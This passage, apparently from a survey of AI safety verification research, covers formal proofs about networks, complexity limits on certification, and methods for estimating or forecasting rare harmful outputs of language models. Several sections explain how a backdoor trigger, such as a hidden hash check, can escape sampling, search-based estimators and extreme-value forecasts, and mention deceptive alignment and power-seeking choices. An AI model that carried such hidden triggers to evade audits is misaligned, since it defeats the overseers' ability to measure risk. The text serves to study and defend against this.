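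The problem gets worse when one part of the model feeds into another. The attention matrix is a product of several smaller matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of these separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proven accuracy useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up in a network. They suggest that typical-case estimates could replace worst-case assumptions, but the result would no longer be a proof.

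*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a follow-up, shows the same difficulty in a general formula. Gross and colleagues had to write their proofs by hand for each task, and the follow-up tries to generate them automatically. It uses a crosscoder, a tool that describes a model's activations in many layers at once as combinations of a limited number of "features". If εₗ is the largest possible error of this description at layer l, then

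εₗ ≤ Kₗ × εₗ₋₁ + the new error at layer l

where Kₗ is the most that layer l can magnify a difference in its input. With K = 2 and a new error of 0.1 at each of ten layers, the bound on the final error is already about 102. On a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the method gives meaningful bounds for single layers of one type but not for the whole model.

Part of the new error comes from several features affecting the same unit at once. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reduces this by penalising these overlaps while training the crosscoder. This raised the strongest feature's average share of the input to a unit from 30% to 60%, and the crosscoder described the activations almost as well as before. The change should make proofs easier, but the remaining errors are too large for a useful bound on a full model.

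Researchers have made progress on individual mechanisms. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) checks a small circuit for closing quotation marks in a model the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. To make this possible, the paper removes a standard component of the network and replaces some attention heads with short programs. The check covers 1,280 prompts, few enough to run through the model directly, so its added value is the verified explanation of the circuit. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead proves that an attention pattern persists throughout a neighbourhood of an input, and demonstrates this for up to four layers of a synthetic transformer. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), accuracy proofs and the use of verifiers to find circuits both still work only on small models.

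### Does complexity theory rule out such proofs?

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe, no algorithm can verify them all in time polynomial in the network's size.

The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. In the puzzle called 3-SAT, one has to make every condition on a list true, where each condition looks like "a or b or not c". Let the network's inputs stand for the variables, with 0 for false and 1 for true. The unit

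ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. Let the first output be 1 minus the sum of all such units, so that it reaches 1 only if every condition holds. To exclude inputs strictly between 0 and 1, a second output adds up ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) for every variable, which is zero only if all the inputs are exactly 0 or 1. Proving that no input makes the first output 1 and the second 0 is then the same as proving that the puzzle has no solution.

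In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) builds a much broader claim on this result. She considers procedures for certifying that an AI system is aligned, meaning that the system behaves as intended on all possible inputs. A procedure is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, complete if it certifies every aligned one, and tractable if it runs in polynomial time. Agarwal argues, for two separate reasons, that no procedure can be all three.

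The NP-completeness result concerns the worst case over all networks, so a verifier could still be fast on most networks, or on the only one a bank cares about. VNN-COMP includes 100 networks that encode 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and three verifiers solved all of them. For systems that can run any computation given unlimited memory, Agarwal argues that verification is impossible, not just slow, because no algorithm can decide such properties for all programs. She notes that this stronger claim does not cover deployed language models with a fixed context window and finite numerical precision.

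Complexity theory can't show that a single network is hard to verify, because a program that stores the right answer for that network would be fast. The useful questions are whether a short proof exists and whether anyone can find it, and both are empirical. In competition, verifiers have solved every ACAS Xu problem but left more than a third of the vision-transformer problems open.

A developer can also make verification more likely to succeed by training the model to be easy to verify, as was done for several of the networks in VNN-COMP. Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that verification isn't clearly doomed if developers can do this and the model satisfies the property with room to spare. A malicious trainer like Snoogle wants the model to be hard to verify, and can choose a network that encodes a problem nobody can solve.

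Agarwal's other reason is that a tractable verifier can check only finitely many inputs. Her main example is a classifier that outputs 1 if x > θ and 0 otherwise, for x between 0 and 1, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. The classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 give different outputs only for x between those two values, so a verifier that never queries that gap can't tell which one it has. But a verifier that reads θ, the model's only weight, has the answer immediately. The proof assumes that the verifier can only query the model, so it establishes a limit on black-box access. Agarwal claims that this barrier would remain even if P = NP. That can't be true for a verifier that reads the weights of a ReLU network and checks a simple property, because this problem is in NP and could be solved in polynomial time if P = NP.

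She also reports an experiment on a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs, trained to output at least 0.5 throughout a square. Interval bounds certified the property on up to 49% of the square, but gave a lower bound of only 0.0002 on the output over the whole square. Loose intervals are enough to explain this result, which Agarwal presents as the gap her theorem predicts. Each ReLU switches on or off along one straight line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. A branch-and-bound verifier could check the linear function on every piece and either prove the property or find a counterexample.

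She recommends that anyone who makes a safety claim state which inputs it covers, exactly what it guarantees and what falls outside it. This advice is sensible and doesn't depend on these theorems.

### What to prove

Verification also requires a formal statement of the property. For ACAS Xu, or for a model that finds the largest of four numbers, this statement is easy to write. For a language model, the desired property might be that it never does anything catastrophic, and nobody can write that as a formula over inputs and outputs. Agarwal's framework assumes a mathematically defined alignment score, so this difficulty is in addition to those she discusses.

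The sentence-classification problems in VNN-COMP use a substitute for the property their designers wanted to check, for example that a medical chatbot recognises certain kinds of question however a user phrases them. The designers generated paraphrases of each sentence, used a separate language model to turn each paraphrase into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around those lists. The verifier then has to prove that a small network gives the same answer everywhere in the box. This statement is precise, but it only approximates the original property, because a phrasing that nobody generated may lie outside the box and many points inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

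Christiano suggested three ways around the problem in 2018, none of which he considered satisfactory by itself.

**A model of the overseer.** Developers could train a model to predict which actions a human overseer would judge catastrophic, and use that model as the specification. It could be very slow, because they would need it only during verification and not when the system is running. Verification would then make a fast model as reliable as the slow one, but the slow model's predictions would still have to be right.

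In amplification, the overseer consists of many steps of a simpler process, such as a person answering small questions. If developers trust a model of the simpler process, they can use it to build a trusted model of the overseer, verify a stronger system against the overseer model, and repeat. They would still need a trusted model for the first round, which Christiano hoped could be confined to narrow questions or weak models, where worst-case guarantees are more feasible.

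**Relaxed attacks.** One way to prove that no bad input exists is to show that even an attacker with more power than any real one would fail. Interval bounds can do this by treating ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1) as independent, which lets the attacker choose combinations of values that no real input produces. Christiano proposed extending a program that recognises catastrophes so that it could also judge these impossible combinations, then searching among them for an attack. This would not require a written specification, but it's unclear what a failed search would prove. Christiano expected the result to have "a subtle statistical interpretation" rather than be an ordinary certificate.

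Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that specification looked like a deal-breaker unless verification was combined with other methods. He accepted that passing guarantees from one model to another could work in theory but expected it to be very resource-intensive. Most verification methods rely on fast, unlimited checks of the specification, but an overseer's judgement is slow. Shah also guessed that a worst-case guarantee would take orders of magnitude more queries than training the model, and that the ratio would grow in more complex environments.

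Christiano answered that a somewhat slower specification should only somewhat increase the computation needed for verification. He also thought the number of queries might stay manageable if the task used nearly all of the model's capacity and the property was easy to satisfy, for instance if some model close to any given model had it. Shah agreed that his own estimate would not always hold and so was not a clear obstruction.

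## Estimating outputs too rare to sample

The accuracy proofs for the four-number models are too loose to rule out rare failures. An inspector who accepts an estimate instead of a proof can target much smaller probabilities. Low probability estimation is the distributional problem of estimating how often a model's output has a given yes/no property on inputs from a stated distribution D, even if random sampling would almost never show it. Wu and Hilton set up a version of the problem with known answers and compared four methods on it.

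### A benchmark with known answers

The models are small transformers with one, two and four layers. Each reads a string of tokens and gives every one of 48,262 possible next tokens a score, called a logit. The model outputs the token with the highest logit, so the only randomness is in the input. For a chosen target token t, the quantity to estimate is

q = Pr [M(x) = t], for x drawn from D

The target token stands in for a harmful behaviour, and a program can recognise it without error. The eight input distributions include strings of random hexadecimal characters and strings of random English or Spanish words. The tokens in a string are independent, so the exact probability of any input is easy to compute.

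To get the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² ≈ 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution and counted the outputs. They then picked target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use at most 2¹⁶ = 65,536 model calls to estimate these probabilities.

Plain sampling fails with this budget. A token with probability one in 100,000 has about an even chance of appearing, and one with probability one in a billion has a 0.007% chance. If the token doesn't appear, we can conclude from the rule of three only that its probability is probably below one in 22,000. Even the reference probabilities treated as true are imprecise for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, calculate that a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion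 samples, so its reference probability has a relative standard error of 48%.

### Searching and reweighting

Two of the four methods use importance sampling. The inspector draws inputs from a different distribution D′ that produces the target token more often, then corrects for having done so. The correction relies on the identity

Pr [M(x) = t] under D = the average over D′ of (D(x)/D′(x)) × [1 if M(x) = t, otherwise 0]

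Each time the target appears, it counts for D(x)/D′(x) instead of 1. Suppose q is one in 100 million and D′ makes every input that leads to t 100,000 times more likely. The target then appears about 66 times in 65,536 samples. Each appearance counts for 0.00001, so the estimate is 66 × 0.00001 / 65,536 ≈ 10⁻⁸, which matches q.

Finding a good D′ is the difficult part, and white-box access helps with it. A model represents each input token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The gradient of t's logit with respect to the embedding at some position shows which changes to that embedding would raise the logit. The inspector can score every possible token at each position by comparing the token's embedding with the gradient there, without running the model on every replacement.

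Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling averages these scores over many inputs and uses them to adjust the token probabilities:

D′ᵢ(s) is proportional to Dᵢ(s) × exp(scoreᵢ(s)/T)

where Dᵢ(s) is the original probability of token s at position i. The constant T controls how hard the method pushes towards the target. If T is too low, D′ concentrates on a few inputs and misses other ways of producing t. The tokens remain independent under D′, so the weights are easy to compute, but the method can't represent a target that appears only if two particular tokens occur together.

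Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling can account for interactions between tokens because it uses the logit that the model actually computes. It takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time. It uses the gradient to propose promising replacements, and an acceptance rule ensures that in the long run the walk visits each input x in proportion to D(x) × exp(t's logit on x / T).

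Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to a language model's randomly sampled answers rather than to its inputs. They hold the prompt fixed and alter the model's activations to get an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one. According to Parulekar and Liu, this takes far fewer samples than querying the original model.

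### Extrapolating from ordinary inputs

The other two methods run the model on ordinary inputs from D, fit a distribution to its internal values, and calculate how often values drawn from that distribution would produce t. They never look for an input that produces t.

The simpler one, Gaussian Logit Difference, records how far t's logit falls below the highest logit on each input and assumes that these gaps follow a bell curve. If the average gap is 12 and the standard deviation is 2, t has the highest logit only when the gap is six standard deviations below average, which happens on about one in a billion inputs. The estimate depends heavily on the fit, and a standard deviation of 2.4 would make it about 290 times higher.

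Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) makes a weaker assumption about the shape of the distribution. It works on the activations just before the model computes its logits:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record these activations.
2. Rescale them so that they vary equally in every direction and no two coordinates are correlated. This step is called whitening.
3. Find the smallest activation, in the rescaled coordinates, that would make the model output t. Its direction is d.
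4. Split each recorded activation into a part a along d and a remainder b at right angles to d.
5. Combine every a with every b, including parts from different inputs, and report the share of the n² combinations that would make the model output t.

With 2¹⁶ samples there are 2³² combinations, which matches the number of samples used to compute the true answers. Suppose that t wins only if a has a feature that one input in 10,000 produces and b has another that is equally rare. About six or seven of the 65,536 samples have each feature, and probably none has both. But about 43 of the 2³² combinations have both, which gives an estimate of one in 100 million. The program doesn't need to test every combination, because for each b the values of a for which t wins form a single interval.

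This is correct only if a and b are independent. Whitening only ensures that they are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. Suppose that a is +10 or −10 with equal chance on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest, and that the relevant part of b has the same distribution. Suppose also that t wins only if both are +10. If a and b are never nonzero on the same input, they are uncorrelated and t never wins, but QLD estimates that it wins on one input in 40,000. If they are always nonzero together, with independent signs, they are still uncorrelated and QLD gives the same estimate, but t wins on one input in 400.

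### The 2024 ranking

In Wu and Hilton's comparison, both importance-sampling methods did better than both extrapolation methods, and all four did better than plain sampling. Of the extrapolation methods, QLD did better than the simple bell curve. Of the importance-sampling methods, the independent-token method did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones. A likely reason is that larger models depend more on combinations of tokens, which a separate score for each position can't capture. With more samples, QLD stopped improving before it caught up with the importance-sampling methods, as one would expect if its remaining error came from the independence assumption and not from a lack of data.

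They scored each estimate q̂ with the Itakura–Saito loss:

q/q̂ − ln(q/q̂) − 1

This penalty is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, and 6.7 for one ten times too low. For errors of a factor of 1,000, the penalties are 5.9 and 992 respectively. Penalizing underestimates more heavily makes sense for safety, since an underestimate can lead a developer to release a dangerous model. But the penalty for an estimate of exactly zero is infinite, and search methods return zero whenever they find nothing. Wu and Hilton therefore passed every method's estimates through a correction of the form a × q̂ᶜ + b, and used the true probabilities to choose the three constants for each method and distribution. The constant b replaces each zero with a plausible small number.

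This correction requires the true probabilities, which an inspector wouldn't have in practice. The 2024 ranking therefore shows how informative the estimates are after the correction, which could differ a lot from how good they are without it.

### What a search cannot find

Wu and Hilton still want methods that don't search for inputs, even though the methods that search did better. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular output, so importance sampling would return zero. But the probability is easy to estimate. If SHA-256 behaves like a random function, each output has probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

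This estimate relies on an assumption about how the function works, which an opponent can violate. Suppose Snoogle builds a model that fails if the hash of its 100-bit input matches a stored string. If Snoogle picked the string at random, almost certainly no input matches it. If Snoogle computed the string from a trigger it chose, the failure probability under uniform inputs is at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ is far too low. The two models look alike to anyone who doesn't know where the string came from.

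Searching also limits what a developer can do with an estimate. Suppose she trains the model to make the estimated probability of a harmful output smaller. An importance-sampling estimate is a weighted count of the failures that the search has found:

estimate = (1/n) × the sum of D(x)/D′(x) over the sampled inputs x on which M fails

To lower the estimate, training has to change the model's output on the inputs the search found, and then the developer searches again. This is adversarial training (searching for inputs on which a model fails and training it on them), except that each failure has a weight. Once the search finds no failures, the estimate is zero and training has nothing left to correct, even if the model still fails on inputs the search can't reach.

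An estimator that doesn't need to find a failing input could still give an estimate above zero in that situation, which the developer could then try to reduce. This possibility motivates the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, which describes the technique as a potential way to mitigate worst-case behaviour, including deceptive alignment. A search during training may not be able to imitate the signs that would cause a deceptive model to misbehave.

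However, training against such an estimator could lower the estimate without lowering the true probability. With QLD, this would happen if training changed how a and b depend on each other in a way that the method doesn't capture correctly. A developer would need some reason to trust the estimate after optimising against it, and accuracy on models that were not trained against it is not enough.

### Splitting one rare event into many common ones

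Parulekar and Liu replaced the recombination step in QLD with multilevel splitting, a technique from physics for simulating rare events. They define an activation's margin as token t's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so t has the highest logit if the margin is above zero. Their method starts with 2,000 activations from ordinary inputs, sets a cut-off that discards the 60% with the lowest margins, and replaces those with copies of the survivors. It then makes small random changes to the copies so that they differ, rejecting any change that takes the margin below the cut-off. It repeats these steps with higher cut-offs until the cut-off reaches zero.

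The estimate is the product of the surviving shares. Each round keeps about 40%, so an event with probability one in a billion takes about 23 rounds, because 0.4²³ ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. This works without sampling a rare event in any single round. However, the random moves require a rule for which activations are plausible. Parulekar and Liu get one by fitting a heavy-tailed bell-shaped curve to each coordinate of the whitened activations.

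They also introduced a loss that stays finite for estimates of zero:

q^(α−2) × ∫ (s − q)(s + ε)^(−α) ds, from s = q to s = q̂

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite, and α sets the relative cost of underestimates. At α = 1.5 an estimate ten times too low costs about as much as one ten times too high. At α = 2 the loss is almost the same as Itakura–Saito. No correction based on the true probabilities is necessary, so Parulekar and Liu could score the estimates as delivered. These are the average losses for the models with one, two and four layers:

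| Method | Equal penalties (α = 1.5) | Underestimates cost more (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent-token search | 225 / 443 / 707 | 84,000 / 338,000 / 538,000 |
| Random-walk search | 456 / 453 / 380 | 312,000 / 285,000 / 279,000 |
| QLD | 67 / 54 / 47 | 8 / 2,000 / 860 |
| Multilevel splitting | 17 / 51 / 28 | 670 / 20,500 / 4,500 |

The search methods ranked first in 2024 but now rank last in every column, because they often return zero for the rarest tokens. The exact size of their losses means little, since it depends on ε, which determines the penalty for an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu also fixed an error in the published QLD program, which improved its results. The better of the two search methods still depends on model size, as Wu and Hilton found, with the independent-token search ahead at one layer and the random walk ahead at four.

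The choice between QLD and splitting depends on how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu attribute this to the independence assumption. The bias is an advantage when underestimates do more harm. Splitting is closer to the truth on average, but its errors vary more from token to token and include some severe underestimates. It also takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD.

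QLD's bias is not a sound reason to prefer it for a safety audit, because the bias is not guaranteed to be upward. In the example with a and b, the same assumption produced an overestimate in one case and an underestimate by a factor of 100 in the other.

Splitting's lead under equal penalties was no longer consistent when Parulekar and Liu left out the tokens with the least reliable reference probabilities. Splitting has its largest advantage on the rarest tokens. In the two-layer model, for tokens that had appeared 5 to 19 times in the 4.3 billion samples, splitting's loss was 18 and QLD's was 108. For tokens that had appeared at least 2,000 times, splitting's loss was 89 and QLD's was 15.

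Splitting depends on its own assumption about the activations. The data contain few extreme activations, so the inspector has to guess how thick the fitted curve's tails are. Parulekar and Liu varied the thickness and tested each version on 12 target tokens with hexadecimal inputs. An ordinary bell curve gave 11 estimates that were too low by a factor of 1,000 or more, their default setting gave one, and the thickest tails gave none. The method may also reach activations that no actual input would produce. For these reasons, they describe its estimates as diagnostic evidence and not as certified bounds.

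### Forecasting from the outside

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small number of test queries to what the worst of a much larger number from the same distribution will do, without looking at weights or activations. They use the randomness in a language model's answers. A query that the model refuses every time a tester tries it may still have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability.

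A tester can estimate the probability that a query produces harmful information by sending the query many times, which requires only black-box access. If the developer reveals the model's next-word probabilities, the tester can compute the probability of one particular harmful answer in a single pass. Jones and colleagues mostly used this second method, because it takes much less computation, though it ignores other wordings of the same harmful information.

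The forecast uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For each query with elicitation probability p, the tester computes the score −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, under which the score that one query in n exceeds is approximately a linear function of ln n. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger n.

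For example, suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. A straight line on this scale means that each tenfold increase in n multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here 2/3. The exponent should therefore be about −2.7 for one query in 10,000 and −1.8 for one in 100,000. The tester would forecast that the worst of 100,000 queries gets a harmful answer about 1.7% of the time, although the worst query in a typical sample of 1,000 did so only 0.01% of the time.

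Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 automatically generated queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all sample sizes, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

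They also tried a setting without attackers, in which 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions) assigned the model roles such as sales or medical assistant. The model answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was, for example, to seek more power. Their forecasts of the highest probability of choosing such an option were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 when no test prompt had pushed that probability above one half, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

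The same scores give the chance of at least one harmful answer in the whole deployment. This chance can be high even if each query is very unlikely to produce a harmful answer. With 100,000 queries that each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one is 63%.

These forecasts are useful given how little access the method needs, and its target is much closer to what a developer worries about than a single token from a four-layer model. But the method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of at most three orders of magnitude. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but checking this directly would be too expensive.

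A separate hidden mechanism would make the forecast fail even without any shift. Suppose one query in a million contains a trigger that always makes the model answer harmfully. A test with 1,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of containing no trigger. The ten highest scores then come from ordinary queries, so the forecast is the same as it would be for a clean model. In a million queries, however, the trigger has a 63% chance of appearing at least once. Extreme value theory describes what happens as the sample becomes very large, and 1,000 queries are too few to reach the part of the distribution that contains the trigger. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. They suggest updating the forecast during deployment, which would help if the highest elicitation probabilities rose gradually. Hilton's model that changes its behaviour in 2032 would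 show no gradual rise.

QLD and multilevel splitting are white-box methods, but both can miss a backdoor. They use activations from ordinary inputs and the final step that turns activations into logits, but they don't analyze the earlier layers. If a trigger detector in those layers stays inactive on all 65,536 samples, both methods give the same estimate for the backdoored model as for a clean one. The search methods do backpropagate through the whole network, but a detector built like the signature verifier in the loan classifier gives them no useful gradient. An estimator can account for such a detector only if it uses the weights that implement it, including those that have no effect on any sampled input.

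## Computing a network's average output from its weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate a network's average output from the weights of every layer, at least as accurately as random sampling could with the same amount of computation. Such an estimate could account for a trigger detector that no sampled input has activated. If the output is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, the average is the probability of a catastrophe.

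The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows the possible gain with an invented example. A program called a catastrophe detector checks the model's outputs and raises an alarm only if three conditions all hold. Suppose we know from the structure of the model that the conditions are independent on inputs from D, and each holds on one input in a million. The probability of an alarm is then

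10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

A rough estimate of each condition's probability takes about a million samples, so three million are enough for the whole calculation. Direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸, which would take 32 years at a billion samples a second.

The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent, which the samples can't confirm. Suppose that whenever the first condition holds, the other two also hold with probability one in 1,000. The probability of an alarm is then 10⁻⁹, a billion times higher than the estimate, but three million samples would still almost certainly contain no alarm. Quadratic Logit Decomposition assumed a similar independence, while ARC wants to derive it from the weights.

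It doesn't require people to understand the derivation. The explanation of a network's structure could be as long and unreadable as the network itself, because another program would read it.

### The matching sampling principle

Suppose we run a model M on N random inputs and average the outputs. The expected squared error is Var[M(x)]/N, where Var is the variance of a single output. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that deduction can always do about as well. In its first version, every network architecture has an estimator G, and every setting of the weights has an explanation π whose length is at most proportional to the number of weights. Given the weights and π, the estimator must meet three requirements for every N:

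- It takes at most a constant times as long as N runs of M.
- Its squared error is at most Var[M(x)]/N.
- It is mechanistic.

ARC writes N as 1/ε², where ε is the error it will tolerate, so ε = 0.01 corresponds to 10,000 samples.

"Mechanistic" has no formal definition. The working rule, according to ARC's Winer, is never to assume that behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have. This applies to parts of the model as well as to the whole. For example, suppose the inputs are 20 bits long, π suggests an average output of 0, and the estimator tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate 1, but a mechanistic estimator may count only the inputs it has checked, so it estimates 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001. If the model outputs 1 everywhere, this estimate is far too low. ARC replies that there must then be a short reason why the model always outputs 1, and that π should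 have included it.

A model that reads 100 bits but uses only the first ten shows how deduction could keep up with sampling. Its outputs on the 1,024 possible ten-bit strings follow no pattern, and 49% of them are 1. The explanation shows that the other 90 bits don't matter, so with time for 1,024 runs, the estimator can check every case and get the exact answer, while a sampler would typically be off by 1.6 percentage points. With time for 512 runs, the estimator checks half the cases and guesses 50% for the rest. Its typical error is then about 1.1 points, compared with 2.2 for the sampler. This gain is modest, which is why ARC conjectures only that deduction can match sampling in general. It expects much larger gains for trained networks because they have more structure.

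The first version of the principle has a loophole, because the explanation π could state the average output and the estimator G could copy it. To prevent this, ARC splits the input into a context c and a remainder x, and requires G to estimate the average over x for a context drawn at random after π is fixed. If c is 100 bits long, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible averages, too many for π to list, so π must contain information that helps G with contexts in general. The error only has to be small on average over contexts. Requiring it to be small for every context would be too strict, since c could encode an arbitrary program that π does not cover.

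### No coincidences

The principle rests on another, which ARC calls the no-coincidence principle. It holds that if a system does something that a simple probabilistic argument makes extremely unlikely, there is a structural reason for it. One of Winer's examples is a random reversible circuit, which shuffles the possible strings of bits. If a five-bit circuit behaves like a random shuffle of the 32 strings, it leaves all of them in place with probability 1/32!, or about 4 × 10⁻³⁶. Anyone who found a circuit that left every string in place would look for an explanation, such as a second half that undoes the first.

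A much smaller example shows how an explanation can correct an estimate. In the formula "(a and b) and (b and c)", each letter is independently true half the time. If we treat the two brackets as independent, we estimate the probability that the formula is true as 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The correct answer is 1/8, because b appears in both brackets. An estimator that is told about the repeated b can get the right answer without trying any inputs.

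The idea is attractive but hard to refute, because ARC can attribute any failed estimate to structure that nobody has found yet. It is also very ambitious, since it would let us estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play, as Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Winer says that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

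### One layer by hand

ARC's most developed result concerns multilayer perceptrons, networks in which every unit takes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the previous layer and applies a simple function such as ReLU. A single unit is easy to analyse. Give it two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each drawn independently from the standard bell curve, and weights 3 and 4:

z = 3x₁ + 4x₂

The sum z, called the pre-activation, also follows a bell curve. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. For a bell curve centred on zero, the average of ReLU(z) is the standard deviation divided by √(2π):

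5/√(2π) ≈ 1.99

This calculation is exact and takes a few arithmetic operations. Sampling would require about 85,000 inputs to estimate the average with a typical error of 0.01.

The second layer is harder because its inputs no longer follow bell curves. If we add another unit with weights 4 and −3 to the first layer, its pre-activation is independent of the first unit's and also has standard deviation 5. Suppose the next layer computes ReLU(a − b), where a and b are the outputs of the two units. The difference a − b has mean 0 and standard deviation 4.13. If it followed a bell curve, the average of ReLU(a − b) would be 1.65. The true average is 1.41, mainly because a − b is exactly zero a quarter of the time, when both units output zero.

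### Cumulants

Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. The third measures lopsidedness. In the example, a − b is symmetric, so its third cumulant is zero, but its fourth isn't. Correcting for the fourth cumulant lowers the estimate from 1.65 to 1.56, which removes about a third of the error.

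Cumulant propagation starts with the cumulants of the inputs and works out those of each layer from the previous one. The weighted sums are the easy part. If each pre-activation is zᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ, then

cov(zᵢ, zₖ) = Σⱼ Σₗ wᵢⱼ wₖₗ cov(xⱼ, xₗ)

and cumulants of higher order follow the same pattern with more factors. This step adds no error. For the ReLU step, the method approximates the function with a series of polynomials suited to a bell curve with that unit's mean and variance. It then computes the new cumulants from the old ones, leaving out the small terms. After the last layer it reports the first cumulant, which is the estimated average output.

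The user picks a maximum order K. Low orders are enough in a wide random network because each pre-activation is a sum of many small contributions, so its distribution is close to a bell curve. Wu and colleagues found that the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the number of units per layer. The estimate was poor in the example with a and b because there were only two units.

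This rate depends on how the method handles cumulants in which the same unit appears more than once. The covariance between two different pre-activations is typically about 1/√n, so the omitted terms shrink as the network gets wider. A unit's variance doesn't shrink with width, and neither does the error from cutting off its series. Wu and colleagues therefore handle these repeated-unit cumulants separately, which earlier versions of the method did not do, and keep one extra total when K is odd. When they removed both changes, the error stopped falling with width and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

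### The 2026 result

A single run of the network takes time of order n², because each layer has n² weights. Sampling therefore needs time of order n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of order ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best method needs only

time of order n/ε²

which is faster by a factor of n, apart from constants. The theorem holds as n grows, under these conditions:

- The number of layers is fixed.
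- The weights are independent draws from a bell curve with variance 2/n, and the inputs are standard normal.
- The activation functions are polynomials, which excludes ReLU. (Wu and colleagues believe the proof can be extended.)
- The target ε² is at most of order 1/n², but does not shrink faster than every power of 1/n.

Without the upper limit on ε², the theorems show only that a simpler version of the method matches sampling. They bound the average error over random choices of the weights, not the error for any particular network, so an inspector couldn't use the estimate as a certificate.

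Wu and colleagues tested their methods on random ReLU networks with 256 units per layer, using reference values from about 17 billion samples. With four hidden layers, the methods beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about 1,000-fold. Spreading the sampled inputs more evenly, a standard improvement to sampling, gained at most a factor of about ten.

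These comparisons count arithmetic operations, excluding redundant work that the current program does. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) acknowledges that the methods often take longer to run than sampling. Wu and colleagues expect better programming to fix this.

For rare events, they replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether the pre-activation exceeds 3, so that the average output became a small probability. With K set to 3, cumulant propagation took about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. That many samples are useless for estimating probabilities well below one in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30% for probabilities around 100 times smaller, or about two in a million, and was more accurate than every alternative down to about two in 100 million. For still rarer events, no method was much better than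 answering zero. The probability in the three-condition example, 10⁻¹⁸, is far smaller than any of these.

The estimates were also used to train a small random network to imitate a larger one, by gradient descent on the estimated error and without running any inputs. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. One possible reason is that sampling errors differ from step to step and partly cancel, while an estimate computed from the weights can be wrong in the same direction every time.

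### Deeper networks

The method's error grows with depth, unlike sampling's. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. At K = 3, doubling the depth would multiply this bound by eight. With eight hidden layers of 256 units, the method did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened this problem to outsiders in 2026 through a contest on the competition platform AIcrowd that allowed any method. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), ARC predicts that the best possible algorithms will avoid sampling entirely. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the first main round used random networks with 32 layers of 256 units, four times as deep as those in the warm-up.

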